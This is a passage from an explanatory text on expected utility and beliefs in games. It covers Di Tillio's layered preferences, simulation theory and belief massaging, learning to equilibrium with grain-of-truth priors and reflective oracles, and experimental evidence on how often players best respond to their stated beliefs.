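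*Subjective expected utility in games* (Di Tillio, 2008) works out in detail how Savage's theory could apply to games. Di Tillio's 2004 slides introduce the problem with another omelette. Bob wants a six-egg omelette, his wife Alice wants a five-egg one, and both hate wasting good eggs. One of the seven eggs in their fridge is rotten, and only Alice knows which. She takes six eggs and breaks five good ones into a bowl, and Bob must decide whether to add the sixth. Alice has reason to leave him the rotten egg if she expects him to throw it away, and a good one if she expects him to use it. Before Bob can sensibly bet on whether the egg is good, he has to consider what Alice wants, what she expects him to do, what she thinks he expects of her, and so on.

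Di Tillio therefore describes Bob's preferences in levels. Bob ranks bets on the egg, then bets that also depend on how Alice ranks her own bets, and so on without end. If everyone's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms and this is common belief, Bob's rankings determine one utility function and one set of beliefs at every level.

The higher levels can reveal beliefs that the lowest level does not. Suppose one player thinks her opponent will choose a particular act with probability 5/6, and another thinks the probability is 5/8. If there are only two prizes and the opponent has only two acts, both players rank simple bets on his choice identically, because both think that act is more likely. But if only the second player thinks he might be certain that she will make a particular choice, the two will rank some bets on his beliefs differently.

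So beliefs about other players can be Savage's probabilities, at least within one game. But Di Tillio, like Savage, assumes that every conceivable act is available in principle. In the game above, making C or D available changed how Column behaved, so the acts have to be imaginary bets that nobody responds to. The theory also doesn't determine what Bob should believe about the egg, and it rules out small sets of types, such as the trusting and wary hunters, because Savage's theorem requires events that can be split into ever less likely ones.

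In *Decisions in games*, Mariotti (1997) argued that Savage's axioms may not be able to justify using subjective probabilities in games, and that other foundations are at least as convincing. Grant and colleagues' approach, in which players rank whole plans, is a later example.

### Beliefs read off choices

A player's beliefs can't explain her choice if the theorist inferred them from that choice. Larrouy and Lecouteux raise this objection to the priors in Aumann's derivation of correlated equilibrium. In the Chicken example, a driver who learns that he is going to yield has reason to yield. That makes sense if a device tells him to yield, but Aumann meant the result to hold without a device, and then the driver can learn what he will do only by deciding. The prior gives him no reason to decide one way rather than the other. Levi had already objected that this approach leaves players with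 nothing to deliberate about.

Aumann accepted part of this. In 1995 he and Adam Brandenburger wrote that a system of beliefs like theirs "does not suggest actions to the players", and described it as a language for talking about actions, payoffs and beliefs. On that reading, the theorem still identifies patterns of play that rational players with a common prior could never produce, but it doesn't show how a player arrives at her probability, which was Colman's question.

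Larrouy and Lecouteux look for an answer in *simulation theory*, a psychological account of how people predict one another, which they take from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. In the Stag Hunt, it works like this:

1. The hunter imagines being in her partner's place, with the wishes and beliefs she thinks he has. For example, she pretends to want as much meat as possible and to expect the other hunter to go for the stag.
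2. She works out what she would do in that position, which is to hunt the stag.
3. She predicts that he will do the same, and chooses her best response.

One hunter's prediction of what the other will do can fail if the other thinks differently. A hunter who always prepares for the worst will hunt hares whatever he expects the other to do. When people don't know what someone else believes, they tend to assume he believes what they do. This leads to mistakes, but it is a simple substitute for common knowledge. If each hunter knows the rules and assumes the other is in the same position, each will believe the rules are common knowledge without thinking through an endless series of beliefs.

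The prediction in this example follows from the belief that the hunter pretended to have, and she could equally have pretended to expect hares. Larrouy and Lecouteux therefore add a process that the game theorist Ken Binmore described in 2009 and called "massaging". A person imagines each piece of evidence she might receive and asks what she would then believe, rather than trusting her first instinct about a prior. Her answers will probably be inconsistent, so she revises them until a single prior fits them all.

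Suppose a hunter feels she would give her partner a 0.6 chance of going for the stag if she saw him carrying a bow, 0.5 if she saw him without one, and 0.7 if she couldn't see him. No prior fits these estimates, because her estimate without seeing him must lie between the other two. She might lower it to 0.57, or decide that she had underestimated how strongly a bow indicates that he will go for the stag. Binmore suggested that in a game each player would also simulate the other's adjustments, and that the result would be a Nash equilibrium.

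Larrouy and Lecouteux find many more possibilities. A hunter may not know in advance whether she will act on hope of the stag or fear of going hungry. If she finds herself choosing the stag, she may conclude that she acted on hope, and suspect that her partner will do the same. Her belief about him then depends on her own choice, as it does for Spohn's players.

The drug deal shows which beliefs survive adjustment. Each person gets 3 if both are honest, 2 if both cheat, and 4 for cheating an honest partner. The buyer can't believe that both will be honest no matter what, because she would realise that the seller could gain by cheating. She can believe that both will cheat no matter what, because neither could gain by being honest instead.

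The buyer can also believe that each will be honest if and only if the other is. If both are honest with probability α and both cheat otherwise, each expects 2 + α. When α is below 1, the buyer sees that the seller could be sure of 3 by being honest unconditionally, so she must revise her belief. When α is 1, the seller has nothing to gain by changing, so she can keep her belief.

Binmore rejects beliefs of this kind. Two rational people in the same position may well reach the same conclusion, but each reaches it because it is the rational one, and neither can change the other's choice by changing her own. Larrouy and Lecouteux reply, much as Spohn did, that the buyer's choice can still be evidence of what the seller is thinking, but their reply has the same weakness as his.

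Larrouy and Lecouteux prove that their adjustment process can support every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, as well as any outcome that is better for everyone than some Nash equilibrium. The process may also lead two people to different beliefs, in which case one is honest and the other cheats. They accept this and conclude that explaining how people actually play requires studying their experience, culture and social norms. Kadane and Larkey recommended something similar in 1982.

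### A grain of truth

Experience is a better source of beliefs when people play the same opponent many times. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such experience can be enough to produce an equilibrium. In their model, each player in an endlessly repeated game has a prior over the strategies the others might be using. She updates it by Bayes' rule and maximises her expected payoff over the whole game, giving later rounds less weight than earlier ones.

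The prior needs to contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives some probability to the strategies the others are really using. Suppose a driver plays Chicken every day against a neighbour who yields on odd days and drives straight on even days. At first she gives this pattern a probability of 1%, and is 99% sure that he yields at random, with a probability of two-thirds each day. After ten days, the moves she has seen are about 1,800 times more likely under the alternating pattern than under random yielding, so she is 95% sure of the pattern.

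If every player's prior contains a grain of truth, their forecasts become more and more accurate, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. They don't need a common prior or any knowledge of one another's payoffs. Kalai and Lehrer require slightly less than a grain of truth, only that each player give positive probability to anything that has a positive probability of happening.

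The condition that each player's prior include the other's actual strategy is harder to meet than it looks, which weakens the apparent support for treating other people as just another source of uncertainty. Suppose each driver thinks the other yields with some fixed but unknown probability. Each responds to the other's past choices, so neither has a fixed probability of yielding, and both priors leave out the truth. The drivers could expand their priors to include drivers who learn this way, but the best response to the new prior might be a more complicated strategy, which the other driver's prior would also have to include.

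John Nachbar showed in 1997 that this difficulty is general. Repeated matching pennies illustrates the basic idea. One player wins a round if the coins match, and the other wins if they don't. Suppose the matcher follows a definite rule that determines her choice after any series of rounds. Her opponent could use a hardly more complicated rule to work out what she will choose next and choose the opposite. He would then win every round. If the matcher could learn to predict him, she would start winning, so she must be unable to learn his rule, however long she plays.

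If the players take a wide and varied range of strategies seriously, and can learn to predict all of them, their own best strategies will fall outside that range. A narrow enough prior can still contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives some probability to the strategy the other player actually uses. For example, two hunters who are each certain from the start that the other will always go for the stag are both right. But they began with an equilibrium and didn't need to learn it.

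The matcher could protect herself by choosing at random, but a maximiser has no reason to do so unless she is exactly indifferent between heads and tails. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young changed each player's payoffs slightly and at random, without telling the other player, so that exact indifference almost never occurs. If one player could forecast the other well, she would act on her forecast. He would see what she did and might change his behaviour, which would make her forecast wrong. Foster and Young proved that in such games perfectly rational players can't all learn to predict one another, even approximately, whatever learning rules they use.

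### A solution that no computer can run

In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found a large class of strategies that avoids Nachbar's problem. The class includes every strategy a computer program could follow, as well as best responses to a wide range of priors over the class itself. A player with such a prior can therefore be right about an opponent who reasons in the same way.

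The strategies are programs that can consult an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. A program can ask the oracle whether another program, which may also consult the oracle, will choose heads with a probability above some threshold. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability equals the threshold, in which case it may answer at random.

The oracle's freedom to answer randomly lets it handle programs designed to defeat prediction. One such program asks the oracle whether the program itself will choose heads with a probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong. But if it says "yes" half the time, the program chooses heads exactly half the time, so a random answer is allowed. In matching pennies, the opponent who tries to do the opposite of the matcher fails for a similar reason.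 When the matcher is indifferent, a random answer settles her choice, and the opponent gets a separate random answer when he asks what she will do.

In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended this work and connected it to Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Maximisers with priors over this class learn to predict one another in a repeated game whose rules they know.

If the players don't know the rules, maximising expected utility may not be enough to bring them to equilibrium. A player may believe that an unfamiliar act is too dangerous to try, and so never find out that it is best. Leike and colleagues showed that players approach equilibrium if they use *Thompson sampling*. From time to time, such a player picks one of her hypotheses at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. She has orthodox beliefs but doesn't maximise expected utility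 given all of them.

No computer could run these strategies exactly, because no program can do what the oracle does. A program can produce a series of guesses at the oracle's answers that eventually stop changing, but it can't determine when they have stopped. The result therefore shows that ideal maximisers could hold consistent beliefs about one another, which some readers of Nachbar might have doubted. It gives no reason to think anyone holds such beliefs, and it makes expected utility even less plausible as an account of what people calculate.

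### Bargainers who learn too little

The players in these theorems see everything their opponents do, but in many games what a player finds out depends on how she plays. Klein, Marx and Scheller (2020), in *Rationality in context*, used computer simulations to study how this affects maximisers.

The 100 simulated agents bargain in random pairs for a fixed number of rounds, between 10 and 20, and then change partners. In each round, both agents make a high or a modest demand. If both demands are high, the agents get nothing and bargain again. Otherwise they reach an agreement that lasts until they change partners. If only one demand is high, the agent who made it gets 3 per round and her partner gets 1. If both demands are modest, each agent gets 2 per round.

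An agent's only decision is her *toughness*, the number of rounds she will hold out before making a modest demand. For example, if agents with toughness 3 and 6 meet for 10 rounds, both earn nothing for the first three. The agent with toughness 3 then makes the modest demand and earns 1 in each of the remaining seven rounds, for a total of 7, while the other earns 21.

The tougher agent learns exactly how long her partner was willing to hold out. The one who gives in learns only that her partner was willing to hold out longer, so she can't tell whether her partner would have given in a round later or never. After each partnership, an agent forms her new belief by weighting her old belief 90% and what she has just learned 10%.

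Klein and colleagues compared five types of agent, starting with 20 of each. Maximisers choose the toughness with the highest expected income in the coming partnership. Experimenters do the same 90% of the time and refuse to give in the other 10%. Of the remaining three types, one always gives in at once, one never gives in, and one becomes tougher after winning and softer after losing.

The experimenters earned more than the maximisers in every setting that Klein and colleagues tried. To check whether this was simply because refusing to give in paid well, the researchers added agents who behaved like experimenters but ignored what they learned when they refused. These agents earned significantly less than the real experimenters, so information accounts for part of the advantage. The experimenters also earned more when the maximisers had 1,000 rounds to learn before anyone's income was counted.

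A maximiser who gives in early never learns how many of her partners were about to give in, so her false belief can survive, like those of the business partners who never tried arbitration. Klein and colleagues conclude that maximising expected utility is too narrow a standard of rationality because it ignores how a person's acts affect the quality of her later beliefs.

The simulations support a more limited conclusion, because their maximisers consider only their current partner. Suppose holding out once costs an agent 5, but what she learns earns her an extra 0.2 in each of her next 50 partnerships. A maximiser who cared about her total income would hold out, because she would gain 10. Experimenting can therefore maximise expected utility. But to value an experiment correctly, she would need to predict how the other agents' toughness will change as they learn too, and Nachbar showed that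 this kind of belief is hard to obtain.

In other simulations, Klein and colleagues charged agents a living cost each round and replaced those who ran out of money with copies of the survivors. When the cost was moderate, agents who always gave in at once survived most often, although they earned the least on average. Agents who started with an extra 50 survived about equally well with any strategy. An expected-utility maximiser could account for the risk of running out of money by giving survival a high utility, so these results are evidence only against maximising expected income.

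### Equilibrium without knowledge of the other player

Harsanyi wanted to derive a player's beliefs from the knowledge that her opponent is rational. Brandl and Brandt show that in two-player games of pure conflict, something different will do. Their theory sorts each player's acts into plausible and implausible ones, for the game itself and for every smaller game made by removing acts. It imposes two conditions:

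- *Rationality*: all of a player's plausible acts are best responses to one and the same belief about her opponent.
- *Inheritance*: plausible acts remain plausible when implausible ones are removed.

In matching pennies, heads and tails must both be plausible choices for both players. Suppose heads were the only plausible choice for the player who wants the coins to differ. If we remove his tails, then by inheritance whatever was plausible for the matcher still is. Her only best response to heads is heads, so heads was her only plausible choice in the original game. If we instead remove her tails from the original game, then by inheritance heads should still be plausible for him, but he does better with tails against heads. A similar argument rules out the other cases in which a player has only one plausible choice.

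Brandl and Brandt prove that in almost every two-player game of pure conflict, the plausible acts are exactly those that players choose with positive probability in the Nash equilibrium. The theory doesn't determine how often to choose each one. A player who thinks her opponent favours heads can still act on that belief, as Kadane and Larkey would advise, provided that she chooses only plausible acts.

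If different plausible acts may be best responses to different beliefs, the largest sets of acts that satisfy inheritance are the sets of rationalizable acts. Bernheim and Pearce derived these sets by assuming common knowledge of rationality. Brandl and Brandt's players don't need to know that their opponents are rational, but they must share an understanding that plausible acts remain plausible when implausible ones are removed.

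That understanding is less secure when the players' interests are not opposed. In Hi-Lo, the two conditions allow High alone, Low alone, or both acts to be plausible, so they leave Colman's problem unsolved. In some games, such as the one with acts A to D, the conditions can't be met. A is Row's only plausible act when C is available, and B is her only plausible act when D is available. Inheritance therefore requires both A and B to be plausible when neither C nor D is available. By the same reasoning, both Left and Right must be plausible for Column.

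In Brandl and Brandt's full example, Column has a third act, which is worth 2 to him if Row chooses A and 1 if Row chooses B. Left and Right are equally good for him only if he thinks Row will choose A with probability 0.4. Each is then worth 1.2, but the third act is worth 1.4. So no single belief makes both Left and Right best responses, and no way of sorting the acts satisfies both conditions.

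The method also stops working with three or more players because two players may disagree about a third player, the same problem that limited Tan and Werlang's derivation of Nash equilibrium. Players may also think that the other players' choices are correlated, and neither condition rules this out.

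## What people do in experimental games

Expected utility allows a player to believe almost anything about her opponent, as long as she then chooses the act that is best given that belief. Experimenters can test this by asking people what they expect the other player to do. Suppose Row has these payoffs:

| Row's payoffs | Column chooses Left | Column chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 5 |

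If she says there is an 80% chance that Column will choose Right, A is worth 2.6 to her and B is worth 4.6. Choosing A would then be a mistake by her own standards, whether or not her estimate is accurate.

### Acting against one's stated beliefs

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, gave people 14 two-player games with three acts for each player. The subjects chose an act in each game and also said how likely their opponent was to choose each available act. On average, they failed to best respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games, whereas someone choosing at random would fail in two-thirds.

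The subjects' stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions did. In an earlier version of the paper, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker suggest that people pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when they predict his choice than when they make their own. Suppose that in the game above, Right is better for Column whatever Row does. Row may notice this when someone asks her what Column will do, and so give Right an 80% chance, but she may still choose A, which would be best if he were equally likely to choose either act (5 against 4). Random slips don't explain the mismatch, because it remained when Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker used a statistical model that allowed for them.

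This result is harder for a defender of expected utility to explain than mistakes in the taxicab problem, because here the experimenter judges people by their own probabilities.

A defender can reply that the experimenter has the wrong utilities. Row might choose A because she cares how much money Column gets, for example. In *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, Pedro Rey-Biel reduced this problem by using games in which the two players' payoffs always added up to £12. A player could give her opponent an extra pound only by giving up a pound herself. In ten such games, 80 students chose the equilibrium act 80% of the time and best responded to their stated beliefs 73% of the time.

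However, concern for the other player probably explains little of the difference between the two experiments. Other researchers report best-response rates of 69% in constant-sum games and 65% in other games for Rey-Biel's later version, *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Normal Form Games* (2009). The earlier version mentions other differences that might matter. Rey-Biel's experiment stated payoffs as small whole numbers of pounds and asked how many of ten opponents would choose each act, instead of asking for the probabilities of one opponent's acts. People also find the taxicab problem easier when it is stated in numbers of cabs.

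A high rate of equilibrium play in constant-sum games doesn't show that people predict each other well, because the equilibrium act in these games is also the safest one, as in the Holmes game. A cautious player can find it without forming a belief about her opponent. On average, Rey-Biel's students expected 58% of their opponents to choose the equilibrium act, although 80% did. In the two games that repeated deletion of dominated strategies could not solve, almost three-quarters of choices were equilibrium acts, but only about half were best responses to the player's stated beliefs.

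Wolff and Folli's *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low* lists best-response rates from seven studies. They range from 52% for Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker to 89% for Charles Manski and Claudia Neri, but the games differ in how often a player would best respond by luck. Manski and Neri's players had only two acts, so a random choice would have been a best response half the time. If some choices are deliberate best responses and the rest are random, a rate of 89% with two acts implies that 78% of choices were deliberate. With three acts, a rate of 69% implies that 54% were deliberate, and a rate of 52% implies 28%.

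### Beliefs that change from one question to the next

Wolff and Folli tested whether people are less consistent when they are less certain of their beliefs. They gave 55 people 24 tasks, each with four labelled boxes. A player won €7 if she picked a different box from the one picked by a randomly chosen participant in an earlier experiment, so her best response was the box she thought that person was least likely to have picked. Before choosing, she saw the choices of other participants in the earlier experiment, in samples ranging from none to all 360.

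Players chose the best response to their stated beliefs 68% of the time, and seeing a larger sample made no difference overall, which surprised the researchers. To explain this, Wolff and Folli proposed that each time a person needs a belief, she draws one at random from a range of beliefs that seem plausible to her. She may therefore choose a box using one belief and report another a moment later.

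Suppose there are only two boxes, and 20% of the beliefs she draws favour the box that is worse given her average belief. Her choice and her report agree if both draws favour the better box, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, or if both favour the worse one, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Her choice is therefore a best response to her reported belief only 68% of the time, although every choice is best given the belief she held when she made it.

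This model explains why more information can have opposite effects. Evidence that supports what a person already thought narrows the range of beliefs she finds plausible, while evidence against it may leave her undecided. In the experiment, when the box a player called least likely was also the least popular in the sample, the rate of best responses rose from about 74% for the smallest samples to 81% for the largest. When the two boxes differed, it fell from about 62% to 47%. These effects remained when Wolff and Folli accounted for how much a mistake would cost, so carelessness when little is at stake does not fully explain them.

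Since Wolff and Folli devised their explanation after seeing these results, their follow-up experiments are a better test of it. In one, 58 people reported their beliefs and reported them again seven seconds later, without any new information. Over half changed which box they named as least likely in at least three of the six rounds. People who had best responded to their first report were about 20 percentage points more likely to name the same box again, as one would expect if they had been more certain.

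In the other follow-up, people best responded more often when they said they were more certain of their beliefs, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation in a person's certainty. Whether the sample agreed with beliefs people had stated beforehand made no detectable difference. Wolff and Folli later simulated their model and found that they should have expected this. They also excluded 30 of the 110 participants under a rule set in advance, because these people picked the box they had called most likely to lose in at least half of the rounds. Some of them may have misunderstood the task, but some may have been the clearest examples of people who don't act on their beliefs.

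If the sampling model is right, players maximise expected utility at each moment. But, as with the Bayesian sampler, no single set of probabilities fits both a player's choice and the beliefs she reports.

### Bad reports or bad choices?

The wording of a question can also change the belief that people report. In *Biases in Beliefs*, Bauer and Wolff (2018) used the same four-box game but had people play against each other, and asked for their beliefs in three ways. People best responded to their reported beliefs 50% of the time when asked about everyone else in the session, 56% when asked about someone who was not their opponent, and 72% when asked about their opponent. Since the computer matched players at random, all three questions should have had the same answer.

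Two biases explain most of the difference. People tend to expect others in general to choose as they did, which makes a player look inconsistent in a game where the aim is to choose differently. They also seem to adjust their beliefs about their own opponent to justify a choice they have already made. People who had already chosen a box put the chance that their opponent had picked the same one at 16% on average, compared with nearly 20% among those who stated their beliefs before choosing.

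When Bauer and Wolff asked people about their opponent before they chose, the best-response rate was 57%. In a different four-box game, they estimated the strength of each bias and removed it from the reported beliefs. The best-response rate was then about 45% for both wordings they tested. So correcting the reported beliefs doesn't bring people's choices into line with expected utility, since some of the apparent consistency between beliefs and choices came from people explaining their choices afterwards.

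Wording can affect choices as well as reports. In another of Bauer and Wolff's experiments, people named €27, €30 or €33 and earned more if fewer others named the same amount. 57% named €33 when the instructions described the game as a series of encounters with single opponents, compared with 38% when the instructions described it as a game against the whole group. The payoffs were the same in both versions.

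Asking people for the same belief several times helps to separate errors in their reports from changes in the beliefs themselves. Friedman and Ward (2020), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, did this with versions of matching pennies in which one payoff varied. They asked each person five times for her belief about how her opponent would play each game, without telling her how anyone had played. A person's highest and lowest answers about the same game differed by 23 percentage points on average. When she gave a higher probability to an opponent's act, she was also more likely to choose the act that does well against it. Careless reports of a stable belief would not predict her choices in this way, so much of the variation was in the beliefs that guided them.

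Unstable beliefs were only part of the explanation. In a preliminary analysis, Friedman and Ward found that random variation in people's choices, given their beliefs, was about as important as random variation in the beliefs themselves. They also found that in every game, most players in one role chose the worse act over some range of stated beliefs, which ordinary noise can't explain. These players behaved as if a large payoff were worth less to them than its size suggested. Risk aversion would normally explain this, but the payoffs were chances of winning a prize. An expected-utility maximiser values twice the chance of a prize exactly twice as much, so she should have chosen the other act.

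A more direct test would turn each player's stated belief into a pair of gambles. Row, who gave Right an 80% chance, would choose between a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.8 and 9 otherwise, and one that pays 5 with probability 0.8 and 3 otherwise. If she chose A in the game but prefers the second gamble, she can choose well when she is told the odds. Her stated belief probably didn't match the one she acted on, although she might treat known odds differently from her own guesses. If she prefers the first gamble, the problem is in how she values the acts or in the experimenter's assumptions about her utility.

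The last round of Wolff and Folli's main experiment came close to such a test. Players saw all 360 earlier choices, including their opponent's, so they had no reason to be uncertain about the odds. Some still failed to best respond. Unless those players misunderstood the information, more accurate reports of their beliefs would not have made their choices consistent with expected utility.

People's preferences, like their beliefs, may change. In some experiments, people can see their opponents' past choices, and so what those opponents seem to want. Wolff (2018), in *If I Don't Trust Your Preferences, I Won't Follow Mine*, found that whether a best response or an equilibrium predicts someone's behaviour in such games depends heavily on whether she believes other people's preferences are stable.

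### Which theory predicts best?

A theory can predict what most people choose even if individuals are inconsistent. In 2017 James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown compared the leading theories on data pooled from earlier experiments and found that combining a few steps of reasoning with noisy choice gave the best predictions. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 17 times as many games.

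A computer generated 1,208 games in which each player has two acts and payoffs range from 1 to 50 points. Treating each player's choice as a separate problem gave 2,416 decision problems. On an online platform, 4,673 people in the United States each played 20 of them, making 93,460 decisions. They faced a new opponent each time and did not learn any results until the end.

Zhu and colleagues fitted each theory to some of the games and tested it on the rest. They also trained a neural network, a flexible program that learns patterns from data, to predict choices directly from the payoffs. The network makes no assumptions about beliefs or utilities, so its accuracy is a rough guide to how much of people's behaviour is predictable. A theory's *completeness* measures how far it gets from random guessing towards the network's accuracy:

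completeness = (error of guessing − error of theory) / (error of guessing − error of network)

For example, if guessing has an error of 0.10, the network 0.02 and a theory 0.04, the theory's completeness is 0.06/0.08 = 75%.

In the table of results, "precision" means how reliably a player chooses the better act, like λ in quantal response equilibrium. Every theory except Nash equilibrium also allows for risk aversion.

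| Theory | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| One step of reasoning, with the same precision in every game | 82% |
| Two steps, with the same precision in every game and a separate estimate of the opponent's | 86% |
| One step, with precision that varies by game | 91% |
| Two steps, with precision that varies by game | 87% |
| Two steps, with own precision and the opponent's expected precision both varying by game | 96% |
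| The same, with the mix of steps also varying by game | 97% |

Nash equilibrium predicts badly partly because it makes no allowance for mistakes. Suppose it predicts that everyone will choose A, and 75% do. Its squared error is (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625, the same as for a guess that half will choose A, even though the equilibrium prediction was right about which act is more popular. A theory that adds some noise to the same prediction would have a smaller error.

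The games may also have favoured theories in which players do little reasoning. Zhu and colleagues included many games in which at least one player has an act that is better whatever the other does. Such a player doesn't need to predict her opponent, so one step of reasoning is enough. Zhu and colleagues also left out games like matching pennies, where the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies.

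The biggest improvement after the first two rows came from letting precision vary from game to game. Zhu and colleagues did this by putting small neural networks inside the theory. These networks estimate from the payoffs how reliably people will choose the better act, and how reliably they will expect their opponents to do so. The theory then calculates expected utilities and choice probabilities as usual, so a reader can trace how it reaches each prediction, which isn't possible with the original network.

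Zhu and colleagues then looked for features of a game that make people less precise, and combined them into an index of complexity. The index rises, for example, when finding the equilibrium takes more steps of reasoning, or when acts are harder to compare. Suppose Column is equally likely to choose Left or Right. If A pays 20 against Left and 10 against Right, while B pays 18 and 8, A is better by 2 on average, which is easy to see because A pays more in both cases. If A pays 40 and 2, while B pays 8 and 30, A is again better by 2 on average, but a player has to weigh a large advantage in one case against a large disadvantage in the other.

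In more complex games, people's choices depended less on which act had the higher expected utility. People also seemed less able to work out what their opponents would do, although this mattered less for predicting their choices than their difficulty in choosing the best response. So even someone with the right belief about an opponent may fail to act on it when the payoffs are hard to compare.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the index measures difficulty by running a second experiment with 500 new games and about 1,000 new people. In more complex games, people took longer to decide and were less sure that they had chosen well. The correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24, so the index accounts for about 5% of the variation between games in either measure.

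Every theory in the table except Nash equilibrium describes someone who calculates expected utilities from possibly mistaken beliefs and then usually, but not always, picks the better act. The results therefore support the expected utility formula as part of a good description of first plays, but they count against the claim that people maximise expected utility. They don't show whether players weight probabilities as in prospect theory, because none of these theories includes such weights.

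Zhu and colleagues concentrated on differences between games, so random errors may also hide differences between people. Wolff (2023) finds that a quarter of players expect others to favour the middle options, and that they act on this belief using a rule of thumb that quantal response doesn't easily explain. The same players can be identified in the 11–20 token game, and the beliefs they state in one game help predict their behaviour in another. A theory that predicts only average behaviour might treat their rule as noise.

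### Accurate or just flexible?

A good fit to real data is no evidence for a theory that could fit any behaviour. Drew Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang proposed a measure, *restrictiveness*, of how much a theory limits the behaviour it can fit. They generate random data of the kind an experiment might have produced, fit the theory to it, and compare the theory's error with that of a simple baseline. Restrictiveness is 1 if the theory fits the random data no better than the baseline does, and 0 if it fits the data perfectly.

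Suppose A has the same advantage over B in each of two games. A theory with one level of precision for both games must predict that the same share of people, at least half, will choose A in each. Now imagine random data in which 90% choose A in the first game and 20% in the second. The theory's best prediction is 55% in both, with a total squared error of 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 from a baseline that always predicts 50%. If the level of precision can differ between games, the theory can predict 90% in the first and 50% in the second, which reduces the error to 0.09.

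If every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely in the random data, the restrictiveness of the first theory is 0.75 with two games and approaches 1 as the number of games grows. The restrictiveness of the second theory stays at 0.5, because that theory rules out only that most people will choose the worse act.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang found that prospect theory can fit a wide range of random valuations of simple lotteries, despite having only a few parameters. By their measure, the cognitive hierarchy model was much more restrictive when applied to random first plays of games. Its success with real players is therefore better evidence that it describes something true about them.

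Zhu and colleagues' best theories resemble the second one in the example because they allow precision to vary between games. Haile and colleagues objected to this kind of freedom, but Zhu and colleagues had to predict the precision from a game's payoffs before testing the theory on that game, so they couldn't adjust it to fit the results. The theories' success on new games shows that people's precision varies predictably with the payoffs.

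Precision may not be the right explanation, because a network inside the theory could also fit some other influence as low precision, such as a concern for fairness that grows with the gap between the players' payoffs. Payoff inequality is one of the features in the complexity index. Response times and people's doubts about their own choices give some support to the precision explanation, because someone who knowingly gives up money to be fair has no particular reason to be unsure of her choice. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by using the same payoffs against a computer that earns nothing and seeing whether people then choose more precisely.

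### Practice and higher stakes

Most of these experiments record how strangers play a game the first time they see it, for small amounts of money. Zhu and colleagues paid a bonus of at most 50 cents, based on one of a person's 20 games. An act worth 10 points more than the other therefore raised her expected pay by only half a cent. For so little money, a person who finds calculating even slightly tiring might sensibly choose without doing it.

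People choose better with practice, even when they aren't told their results. In Wolff and Folli's main experiment, the best-response rate rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each task, or about 18 points from the first task to the last. When people do see the results, as in Nagel's guessing game, their choices often move towards equilibrium. According to Rey-Biel's review, equilibrium predicts play quite well in repeated games where each player has two acts, but less well where each has four to six.

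Repetition doesn't guarantee that people best respond to their beliefs. In two of the experiments on Wolff and Folli's list, people played the same game repeatedly. They best responded 75% of the time in the one by Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter, where they had two acts, and 63% of the time in the one by David Danz and colleagues, where they had three. The second rate is lower than the one Rey-Biel found in games that people played only once. A player can learn from experience what her opponents usually do and still not be good at using that knowledge.

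The effect of higher stakes is also uneven. People seemed to reason further in the guessing game when more money was at stake. But in a 2023 study, Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered students in Kenya more than a month's income for solving problems known to produce errors, including one about base rates. The students took about 40% longer than they did for ordinary stakes, but their answers improved little or not at all. The problems involved no other players, so the results don't show what would happen in games, where thinking harder may also change what a player expects of others.

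Professional sport combines large stakes with years of practice. In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders studied serves in major tennis matches, mostly at Wimbledon. In equilibrium, a server must win equally often whichever side she serves to. Players came close to this, much closer than most people do in similar laboratory games. But they switched sides too often for their serves to be random, so an opponent who noticed the pattern could have predicted the next serve slightly better than chance.
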